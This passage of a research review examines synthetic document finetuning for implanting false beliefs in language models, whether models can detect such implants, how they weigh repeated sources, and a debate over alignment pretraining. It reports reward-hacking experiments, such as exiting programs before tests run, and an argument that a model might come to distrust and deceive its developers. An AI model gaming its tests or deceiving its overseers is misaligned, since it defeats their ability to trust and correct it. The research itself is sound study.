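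The study gave Qwen3-8B models a claim in their prompt and counted how many of the ten highest-scoring words expressed falsity, such as "wrong", "mistaken" or their Chinese equivalents. The figures below average this count over layers 16 to 28, measured just after the model read the claim.

| Model and claim | Falsity words among the top ten |
|---|---|
| Original model, false claim | 0.534 |
| Original model, true claim | 0.007 |
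| SDF model, its own implanted claim | 0.006 |
| SDF model, a claim implanted in another model | 0.324 |

By this measure, an SDF model responds to its own implanted claim as the original model responds to a true one. The training hasn't removed all signs of falsity, because the SDF model still responds to other false claims, though perhaps more weakly than the original does.

The same study also tested a different kind of model, trained to believe whatever claim appears in a special tag. For ordinary false statements in the prompt without the tag, the average count fell from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained models. Fitting a new lens to each trained model gave similar results, so an outdated lens doesn't explain the drop. A low count can therefore reflect a general loss of sensitivity as well as belief in a particular claim.

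It is also unclear how well the lens predicts behaviour. In the main model trained with the tag, the readings for individual claims didn't predict which ones the model would abandon after two objections (an AUROC of 0.47). After reinforcement learning, the AUROC was 0.79.

The lens results may differ from those of the adversarial probes, which detected most false implants, because the lens registered only activations that pointed towards particular words. The probe could use any direction that separated the examples. A model may represent an implanted claim differently from organic knowledge without connecting that difference to the word "false". The two experiments used different models, so this explanation still needs to be tested on a single model.

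### Confusing real and invented things

SDF can also affect judgements about things that the documents never mention. In the previous section, Qwen3-14B became much more likely to call Harry Potter real after SDF. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* applies the same test, which comes from Nutter and colleagues, to 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each trained on one false claim. It asks whether a named thing is real or fictional and compares the probabilities of the two answers. The score is

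separation = average P(real) for real things − average P(real) for fictional things

A separation of 1 means perfect discrimination and 0 means none. The original model gave real things an average probability of 0.946 and newly invented ones, such as the Ondari River, 0.008, so its separation was 0.938. After SDF the averages were 0.963 and 0.343, so the separation fell to 0.620. For well-known fiction, such as Hogwarts, the separation fell only from 0.992 to 0.925.

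*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* found a related change using truth probes. It trained Llama 3 models on documents about one of three egregiously false claims, then tested them on 40 simple statements, such as "Shakespeare wrote The Hunger Games". In the 8B model, the gap between the probe's average probabilities for true and false statements fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Fitting a new probe after training didn't remove the effect.

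Training on travel bookings or ordinary assistant conversations left the gap about the same. But training on maths problems reduced it to 0.75, so a smaller gap doesn't prove that a model has learned falsehoods. The change came from true statements looking less true in the 8B model, and from false statements looking less false in the 3B model. In the test with invented rivers and minerals, almost all the change came from fictional things seeming more real.

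A researcher with the original model could treat such changes as a sign that SDF took place, although the changes don't show which claim was implanted. They may also make it harder for the trained model to detect its own implanted beliefs. If it is more willing to accept an invented river, it is probably also less likely to doubt an invented expert who supports an implanted belief.

A more useful clue for the model might be a belief that doesn't fit with its other beliefs. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* found that in the 8B model, the probe's probability for the cake claim rose from 0.09 to 0.47, while its average probability for 20 related statements, which should also have risen, fell by 0.02. In the 3B model, that average rose by 0.27. The 8B model seems to have learned the claim without many of its consequences, so a search for contradictions might expose the claim.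 But Slocum and colleagues found that their larger models applied implanted beliefs to distant questions and rarely abandoned those beliefs when told to look for contradictions.

### When a trace counts as self-knowledge

A model that correctly names its implanted claim may not have found it by introspection. Lindsey proposes four conditions for genuine introspection. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the internal state it describes. The model must not have inferred that state from its own earlier output, and it must have represented being in that state before reporting it.

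The last condition is the hardest to establish. Lindsey gives the example of a model whose activations someone has altered to make it say "love". If asked what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and then add "love" because that word has become more likely. The answer is correct, but the model didn't recognise anything about its own state. A model could name an implanted claim in the same way, only because the trace makes that subject more likely to come up.

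To make this explanation less likely, Lindsey asked models whether they noticed an injected thought, then added the activation pattern for some concept. Being more likely to say the concept's name wouldn't by itself make a model answer "yes". Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time when the pattern had a suitable strength and location. Models can therefore sometimes notice an unusual pattern in their activations.

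That ability may not extend to SDF. Lindsey added a pattern to a model's activations without changing its weights, so the pattern could stand out from the normal activations. SDF changes the weights, which shifts the activations even when the model reads unrelated text, so the shifted activations are normal for the trained model. It might detect the shift only if it kept some record of its earlier state, and none of these experiments shows that it does.

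Researchers could test whether a model uses a trace by altering the trace. If removing the shift in activations stopped the model from naming the implanted claim, that would show that its answer depends on the shift. To show that the model can recognise implants, researchers would also need to find a trace whose removal made the model worse at distinguishing implanted beliefs from organic ones.

### A belief that didn't guide later learning

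Original beliefs can also leave traces that affect a model without appearing in its answers. *Shallow Beliefs* looked for these traces by training a model further instead of questioning it. The experiment was about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in a task, such as ending a program before its tests run. Models that learn to do this in reinforcement learning can start to misbehave in unrelated situations. Telling the model in its training prompts that the hacking is acceptable can prevent this, as in the earlier example of inoculation prompting.

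The study tried to achieve the same result with SDF by training Llama 3.3 70B on documents that presented reward hacking as a legitimate way to help developers find flaws. The model then endorsed this view when asked directly, in related tasks and when challenged. It also rated its own hacks more favourably than the original model did.

The next step was reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with faulty tests. If the implanted belief worked like the prompt, the model should have learned to hack without becoming misaligned more generally. Instead, the four SDF runs had average misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, while five runs without SDF or a protective prompt scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Chance alone would rank all four SDF runs above the other five once in 126 times. Models with a protective prompt and no SDF scored about the same as models that never learned to hack.

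In another case, SDF could influence later learning. *Shallow Beliefs* trained a model on documents that linked reward hacking with consequentialism, the view that only outcomes determine whether an act is right. After the same reinforcement learning, this model gave consequentialist reasons much more often. Hacking alone had little effect on the original model's ethical reasoning, so the documents created a new association and did not have to replace an old one.

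One explanation is that pretraining had already linked reward hacking with bad behaviour, and that SDF changed what the model said without removing this link. The link would then have guided learning even though the model's answers no longer reflected it. If so, asking a model what it believes could miss an older belief that still affects how it develops.

The study also suggests a less favourable explanation, that the documents strengthened the link by discussing reward hacking and alignment together so often. SDF made the model hack sooner and raised its scores on one misalignment test even before reinforcement learning. But the gap between the two groups remained when the researchers excluded that test.

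The experiment used one model, one set of coding problems, and LoRA training. The implanted belief was also partly about values, so a belief about oven temperatures might behave differently. A comparable test would be to train the cake model on ordinary baking texts that give no temperatures and check whether it returns to 350°F. If it did so faster than a model that had never learned that figure could learn it, some of the original knowledge must have survived.

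## Whether a model could infer that a belief rests on a single synthetic source

Suppose a reader learns about Dr. Elena Marconi's discovery from 20 articles, then finds out that one press office wrote them all. She should trust the discovery less, even if she can't find a mistake in any of them. A model could in principle reason the same way about its own beliefs. It would have to recall the documents that support a belief, group them, infer that they share an origin, and lower its confidence.

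Recall may be the hardest step, since a trained model no longer has access to its training documents. It could instead write down what it associates with the claim and examine that. But a model writes in much the same style about everything, so its recollections of organic documents would look as uniform as those of synthetic ones. The content would be a better guide, for instance if the same expert supported the claim in every recollection. Even a model that correctly identified the claim with the synthetic source might be responding only to how salient that claim is, as in the self-reports described earlier.

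### What agreement is worth

Philosophers have studied a similar problem with human witnesses. Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once we know the guru's opinion, a follower's agreement is certain whether the opinion is true or false:

P(follower agrees | guru believes it, true) = P(follower agrees | guru believes it, false) = 1

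A follower who agrees with a guru whether or not the guru is right adds no evidence beyond the guru's word, and neither do a thousand followers like him. But a follower doesn't have to be fully independent to add some evidence. If she sometimes rejects the guru's mistakes, she is more likely to agree when he is right, so her agreement counts for something.

Jennifer Lackey, in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013), objects that people who depend on a source are rarely completely passive. Someone may rely entirely on an expert's word and still have checked the expert's record and watched for signs of error. That person's agreement is then some evidence of the expert's reliability. Similarly, a baker who copies 350°F from a cookbook would probably notice if his cakes came out raw.

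An SDF generator is much closer to Goldman's follower. It is prompted to assume the claim, so it writes in support of 450°F whether or not anyone bakes at that temperature. Its 40,000 documents therefore add no evidence beyond the universe description.

A model that trains on the documents doesn't know that they came from such a generator, so it has to weigh two possibilities. Let s be the prior chance of a common source that would write the documents whether or not the claim is true. Let q be the chance that such a source would produce the pattern the model observed, and let a be the chance that independent witnesses would produce it if the claim were true. If the claim is false, the chance that independent witnesses would all support it is close to zero. Then

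P(pattern | claim true) = s·q + (1 − s)·a

P(pattern | claim false) ≈ s·q

Dividing the first line by the second gives the likelihood ratio, the number by which the documents should multiply the odds that the claim is true:

likelihood ratio = 1 + (1 − s)·a / (s·q)

The table uses s = 0.01 and q = 0.5, and a claim that the model would otherwise give a 10% chance of being true. (The numbers are invented.)

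| a | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the claim is true | Chance of a common source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 92% | 9% |
| 0.05 | 10.9 | 55% | 50% |
| 0.001 | 1.2 | 12% | 98% |

Uniform style suggests a single source because independent writers are unlikely to produce it. If thousands of people had independently discovered that cakes bake best at 450°F, they would agree about the temperature, but they wouldn't all use the same turns of phrase or quote the same invented expert. A single generator routinely produces this kind of repetition. A missing citation trail is also less likely if the sources are independent.

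The number of documents doesn't appear in the formula. If independent witnesses and a common source are equally likely to produce the pattern (a = q), the ratio is 1/s, or 100 in this example, whether there are 40 documents or 40,000. If a model instead treated the documents as independent, and each was only 10% more likely to exist when the claim was true, 40,000 of them would give a ratio of 1.1^40,000, a number with more than 1,600 digits.

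A model that has read about SDF has reason to use a higher s. At s = 0.5, the ratio for a = q is only 2. Slocum's group trained models on paraphrases of a post about SDF, which should therefore have weakened their implanted beliefs, but the beliefs were as strong as usual. Either the models didn't make the inference or they didn't apply it to the documents used to implant the beliefs.

The formula treats witnesses as either independent or wholly dependent, and it ignores popular mistakes, which many people can repeat without an organised source. Real sources often share only some of their errors. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give a standard result for numerical estimates with normally distributed errors of equal variance. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, then k sources are worth

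k / [1 + (k − 1)·ρ]

independent ones. With ρ at 0.1, 40,000 estimates are worth about 10. With ρ at 0.5, they are worth about 2.

Shao and colleagues calculated the exact weight of three agreeing reports from one source, where each report is either right or wrong and has a 65% chance of being right. The three count as 3 independent reports if their errors are unrelated, 1.70 at a correlation of 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6, and 1 if they always err together. *Fusing Data with Correlations* (2015) applies the same principle to databases that draw on many websites. In one of its examples, four of five sources supply the same fact, but three of those four are correlated and so count for less.

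### Do models discount repeated reports?

Researchers can test part of this reasoning without training a model by putting the reports in a prompt. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) gave four models 80 false claims about invented people, along with news reports from invented outlets, and asked whether each claim was true. Without a report, the models accepted at most 1% of the claims.

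| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three copies, with a note that they share one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Three different wordings | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
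| Three different wordings, with a note that they are rewrites of one story | 57% | 99% | 97% | 36% |

Llama and phi4 treated copies from different outlets as confirmation, and a note about their common source made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted most claims after one report, so repetition could have little further effect.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most sensitive to where the reports came from, but it was also the most persuaded by varied wording, which SDF documents use to present a claim. It seems to have treated the note as a warning, not just as information about the number of sources. Three copies of one story are still one report, so a model that counted sources would have accepted about 64% of the claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none, and it also rejected all the true claims about invented people when they carried the note.

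In one variation, Metales and colleagues attributed the three identical reports to Reuters, AP and BBC News, and acceptance fell to 55% for phi4 and 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three rival organisations would seldom publish exactly the same text, which may explain the drop.

Some models distinguish well between a separate observation and a second report of the same one. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested models with messengers who passed on observations about a disputed fact. For Qwen3.5-27B, repeating a message changed the share of answers that favoured one side by 2.0 percentage points, and adding a second messenger with the same observation changed it by 5.7. When the second messenger had a separate observation, the share changed by a further 58.7 points. This further change was 75.0 points for GPT-5.4 and 42.3 for GPT-6 Sol.

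This sensitivity depends on what else is in the prompt. In scenarios that also varied the sources' track records and the quality of their evidence, independence had an effect of 70.2 points on GPT-5.4 but 0.7 on GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol may have been attending to the track records, since in another test it changed sides every time Zhang and colleagues swapped them.

A model may recognise that documents share a source and still not use that information. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested this with medical papers, since one clinical trial often leads to several publications. For example, two papers on the migraine drug erenumab came from the STRIVE trial and a third from the separate ARISE trial. Asked which paper added an independent study, GPT-5.5 chose correctly in all ten attempts for each of three medical questions. But in separate conversations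 about how well the evidence supported each claim, it counted the second paper from the same trial as independent corroboration in all five attempts. Telling the model to group papers by trial removed the error on two further questions, where it had made the error four times out of five. The tests covered only a few medical questions, and the repeated attempts mostly show that the answers were stable.

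In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) found a similar gap between checking an answer and using the result, in a much larger experiment with 12 models. On one set of logic problems, models adopted 93–100% of suggested answers that they had correctly rejected when asked to check them. In some models, a signal that an answer was wrong could be read from the activations, but changing that signal hardly affected the final choice. A model might likewise represent the documents supporting a belief as related and still hold the belief just as firmly.

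The strongest recent models can weigh reports correctly when a prompt supplies all the numbers. Shao and colleagues gave models six reports from two sources, stated how reliable and how dependent the reports were, and asked for a probability. They also tested an instruction to count each source only once. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed it almost exactly in all 744 cases where the reports' errors were independent. This discarded real evidence and raised the models' mean squared error by 0.044, equivalent to a typical error of about 21 percentage points. Shao and colleagues had predicted almost exactly this increase for a model whose answers were correct to begin with. The same instruction improved the answers of the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 when reports from a source always erred together, because the model had been giving those reports too much weight.

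Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found in *Whose Facts Win?* that repeating a claim can make models prefer a source they would otherwise trust less. Prompting didn't sufficiently correct this, but finetuning taught models to ignore the repetition.

### Seeing that documents belong together

All these prompts put the reports side by side, and many also state which reports share a source. A model trained on SDF documents has neither advantage.

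Metales and colleagues tried to find related reports automatically. A detector that looks for shared runs of words linked 92% of lightly edited news reports to their originals, but it missed all 200 reports that phi4 had rewritten in its own words. They therefore measured how many of the names, dates, figures and other details in a later report were new:

novelty = details absent from the earlier report / all details in the later report

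If a report contains ten such details and eight are in an earlier report, its novelty is 0.2. The detector classifies any report with a novelty below 0.4 as a copy. Rewrites had a median novelty of 0.21, compared with 0.68 for independent reports of the same event. The detector caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports.

It did much worse on articles that journalists had written from the same press release or agency story, identifying only 17% of 63 pairs. Such articles usually add their own names and figures. SDF documents are probably more like these articles than like rewrites, since each one places the shared facts in a new setting with new minor characters. Comparing documents two at a time would then miss many of the links, though details that recur across thousands of documents would still stand out.

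### Teaching a model to name its sources

Ordinary training does little to teach a model which document a fact came from. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tried to change this in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* by giving each training document an identifier. They generated 100,000 documents, each containing facts about two to four invented people. Each identifier combined the first three letters of those people's surnames, as in "bro-goo-aus-joh". They trained a model on all the documents, then finetuned it to answer questions about some of them and cite the right identifier. Finally, they tested whether it could cite the others.

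It did so reasonably well, and the training had little effect on how well the model predicted text in general. Developers often pack several documents into one training sequence, and at first the model linked identifiers to facts from neighbouring documents. Khalifa and colleagues had to block it from using one document when predicting another. They also had to show it each document several times, with the sentences in a different order each time.

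Apart from these shuffled versions, each fact appeared in only one document, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model can count its sources. Khalifa and colleagues left answers with several sources to future work. A model trained this way might cite one document for the claim about the 450°F oven without detecting that 40,000 others came from the same universe description. An identifier for the whole batch would make the common source explicit. The tag that Slocum's group uses is close to this, but the model never learns to produce it.

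Even a model that could identify its sources might not be able to undo the effect of repetition after training. Metales and colleagues simulated a small model that keeps learning from a stream of news. When it trained on every report, it absorbed 86% of the false claims about invented people. When it trained on only the first report of each claim, it still absorbed 83%, but it also reviewed claims it had already accepted, so it saw most of them more than once. Removing copies before another model judged the claims helped more, cutting the share of copied false claims that the judge accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points, depending on the judge. This kind of filter runs before training, when the documents can still be compared.

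### The dispute over alignment pretraining

In June 2026, users of the online forum LessWrong debated what would happen if a model worked out that its developers had fabricated part of its training data. They were discussing alignment pretraining, which adds documents about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, had used it on models with 6.9 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions about scenarios like those in the documents, the share of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%.

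Variengien (2026), in *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, argues that a capable model will recognise such documents because a language model wrote them and nothing else in the corpus refers to them. Earlier experiments by Krasheninnikov showed that models can learn to give unreliable documents less weight. Variengien suggests that the personality a model develops has to fit what it has noticed about its data. One character who would fit is a child who rebels when she finds out that her parents taught her a false picture of the world. A model that identified with this character might distrust its developers and deceive them. Variengien calls the argument speculative and recommends honest training data, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which is meant to influence Claude's values without changing its beliefs about the world.

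One commenter replied that source reliability had made little difference in the experiments by Slocum's group. This is right for plausible claims, but disclaimers did weaken belief in egregiously false ones. Variengien answered that the same work had found that some implanted beliefs were brittle and distinguishable from genuine knowledge, and that more capable models might separate the two more sharply. Variengien also compared the 11 billion tokens of synthetic text in alignment pretraining with 20 million in the experiments by Slocum's group and perhaps 2 million in Krasheninnikov's.

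The 11 billion tokens are the whole dataset that Tice and colleagues generated, which has 14,944,632 documents. About half of the documents show AIs behaving badly and were used to train a comparison model. The model trained on good examples received about 5 billion synthetic tokens in pretraining and 500 million in a later stage, or roughly 1% of its data. That token count is half of Variengien's figure but 275 times the amount in a typical SDF run, so the objection about scale stands. The documents cover 2,671 scenarios, each with an average of about 2,800 versions in which the AI behaves well, so a model that could compare them would have plenty of repetition to detect.

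Another commenter doubted that a model would notice in time. It would need to understand its own situation during pretraining, or later recall the documents in detail and reason about them. By then the documents would have had their effect, and the model would have read so many other synthetic documents that it would have no reason to single these out. Variengien agreed that a base model has no settled personality that could resent anything. But pretraining could still give synthetic and real documents different internal representations, and the personality that forms later could use that difference to reason about its training. The adversarial probes discussed earlier are some evidence of such a difference, but only for some false claims in a small model.

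The same commenter questioned why a model would expect its data to be natural, since developers use synthetic documents for many ordinary purposes and choose organic ones according to quality, availability and cost. Variengien replied that the difference between exercises that improve a model's abilities and documents that claim to describe the world would matter to the model. This seems to be Variengien's strongest point, because an invented news report might mislead readers about its origin in a way that an artificial maths problem doesn't.

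Several people in the discussion favoured telling models openly what the documents are for, and Variengien supported this as an easy precaution. It would probably make the documents a little less effective, since warnings in *Negation Neglect* reduced belief only slightly. Openness also makes the documents evidence of what the developer wants. Sharing a source doesn't weaken thousands of stories about how a developer wants its model to behave, because the developer is the best authority on its own wishes. A common source is a problem only when the developer presents the stories as independent evidence about the world.

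No experiment has tested the backfire argument directly. The models that Tice and colleagues trained still behaved better than the ordinary model after post-training. When both had a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, Tice's models made misaligned choices 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary model. OpenAI trained a model similar in size to its o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of the same documents. In tests based on conversations, this model behaved at least as well as one trained without them, and in tests with more realistic tasks the average difference was insignificant. Neither result shows any sign of distrust, but Variengien's argument concerns models that understand their situation much better than these do, and a model that had learned to hide its distrust might also do well on these tests.

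### Synthetic, implanted and false

A model that identifies a document as machine-written has learned little about why it was written, because so much ordinary text is now machine-written. Graphite, a marketing company, estimated in 2025 that about half of new English-language web articles had been machine-written since late 2024. Ahrefs, which makes search tools, examined 900,000 new pages in April 2025 and found some machine-written text in 74% of them, but only 2.5% were entirely machine-written. The study of American newspapers mentioned earlier estimated that about 9% of new articles contained at least some machine-written text. These estimates cover different kinds of pages and use different detectors and different thresholds for counting a page as machine-written. They also describe new pages, so the share in a corpus that goes back many years is lower.

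Suppose, hypothetically, that 30% of the documents in a corpus are machine-written and one document in a million belongs to a set designed to implant a belief. Even if the model recognises every machine-written document, the chance that any one of them belongs to that set is only one in 300,000. Most of the others will be product pages, summaries and news stories published to attract readers.

A common source isn't unusual in organic text either. Metales and colleagues searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-copies and found that 18.9% closely matched an article from another outlet. In a sample of 150 matching pairs, the most common explanations were news agency stories and shared ownership. A true Reuters report may appear in dozens of newspapers, so a model that rejected every claim with a single origin would reject a large part of the news.

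A synthetic origin also doesn't make a claim false. The formula given earlier assumed that a common source would be equally likely to produce the documents whether the claim is true or false. If it isn't, its choice of claim is itself evidence. Suppose the chance that a common source produces the documents is 0.5 for a true claim and 0.125 for a false one, as it might be for a developer who mostly teaches models facts about themselves. With s = 0.01 and a = 0.001, the likelihood ratio rises from 1.2 to 4.8. If the two chances are reversed, as they might be for a laboratory that studies false beliefs, the ratio is 0.45, and the documents should lower the model's confidence in the claim.
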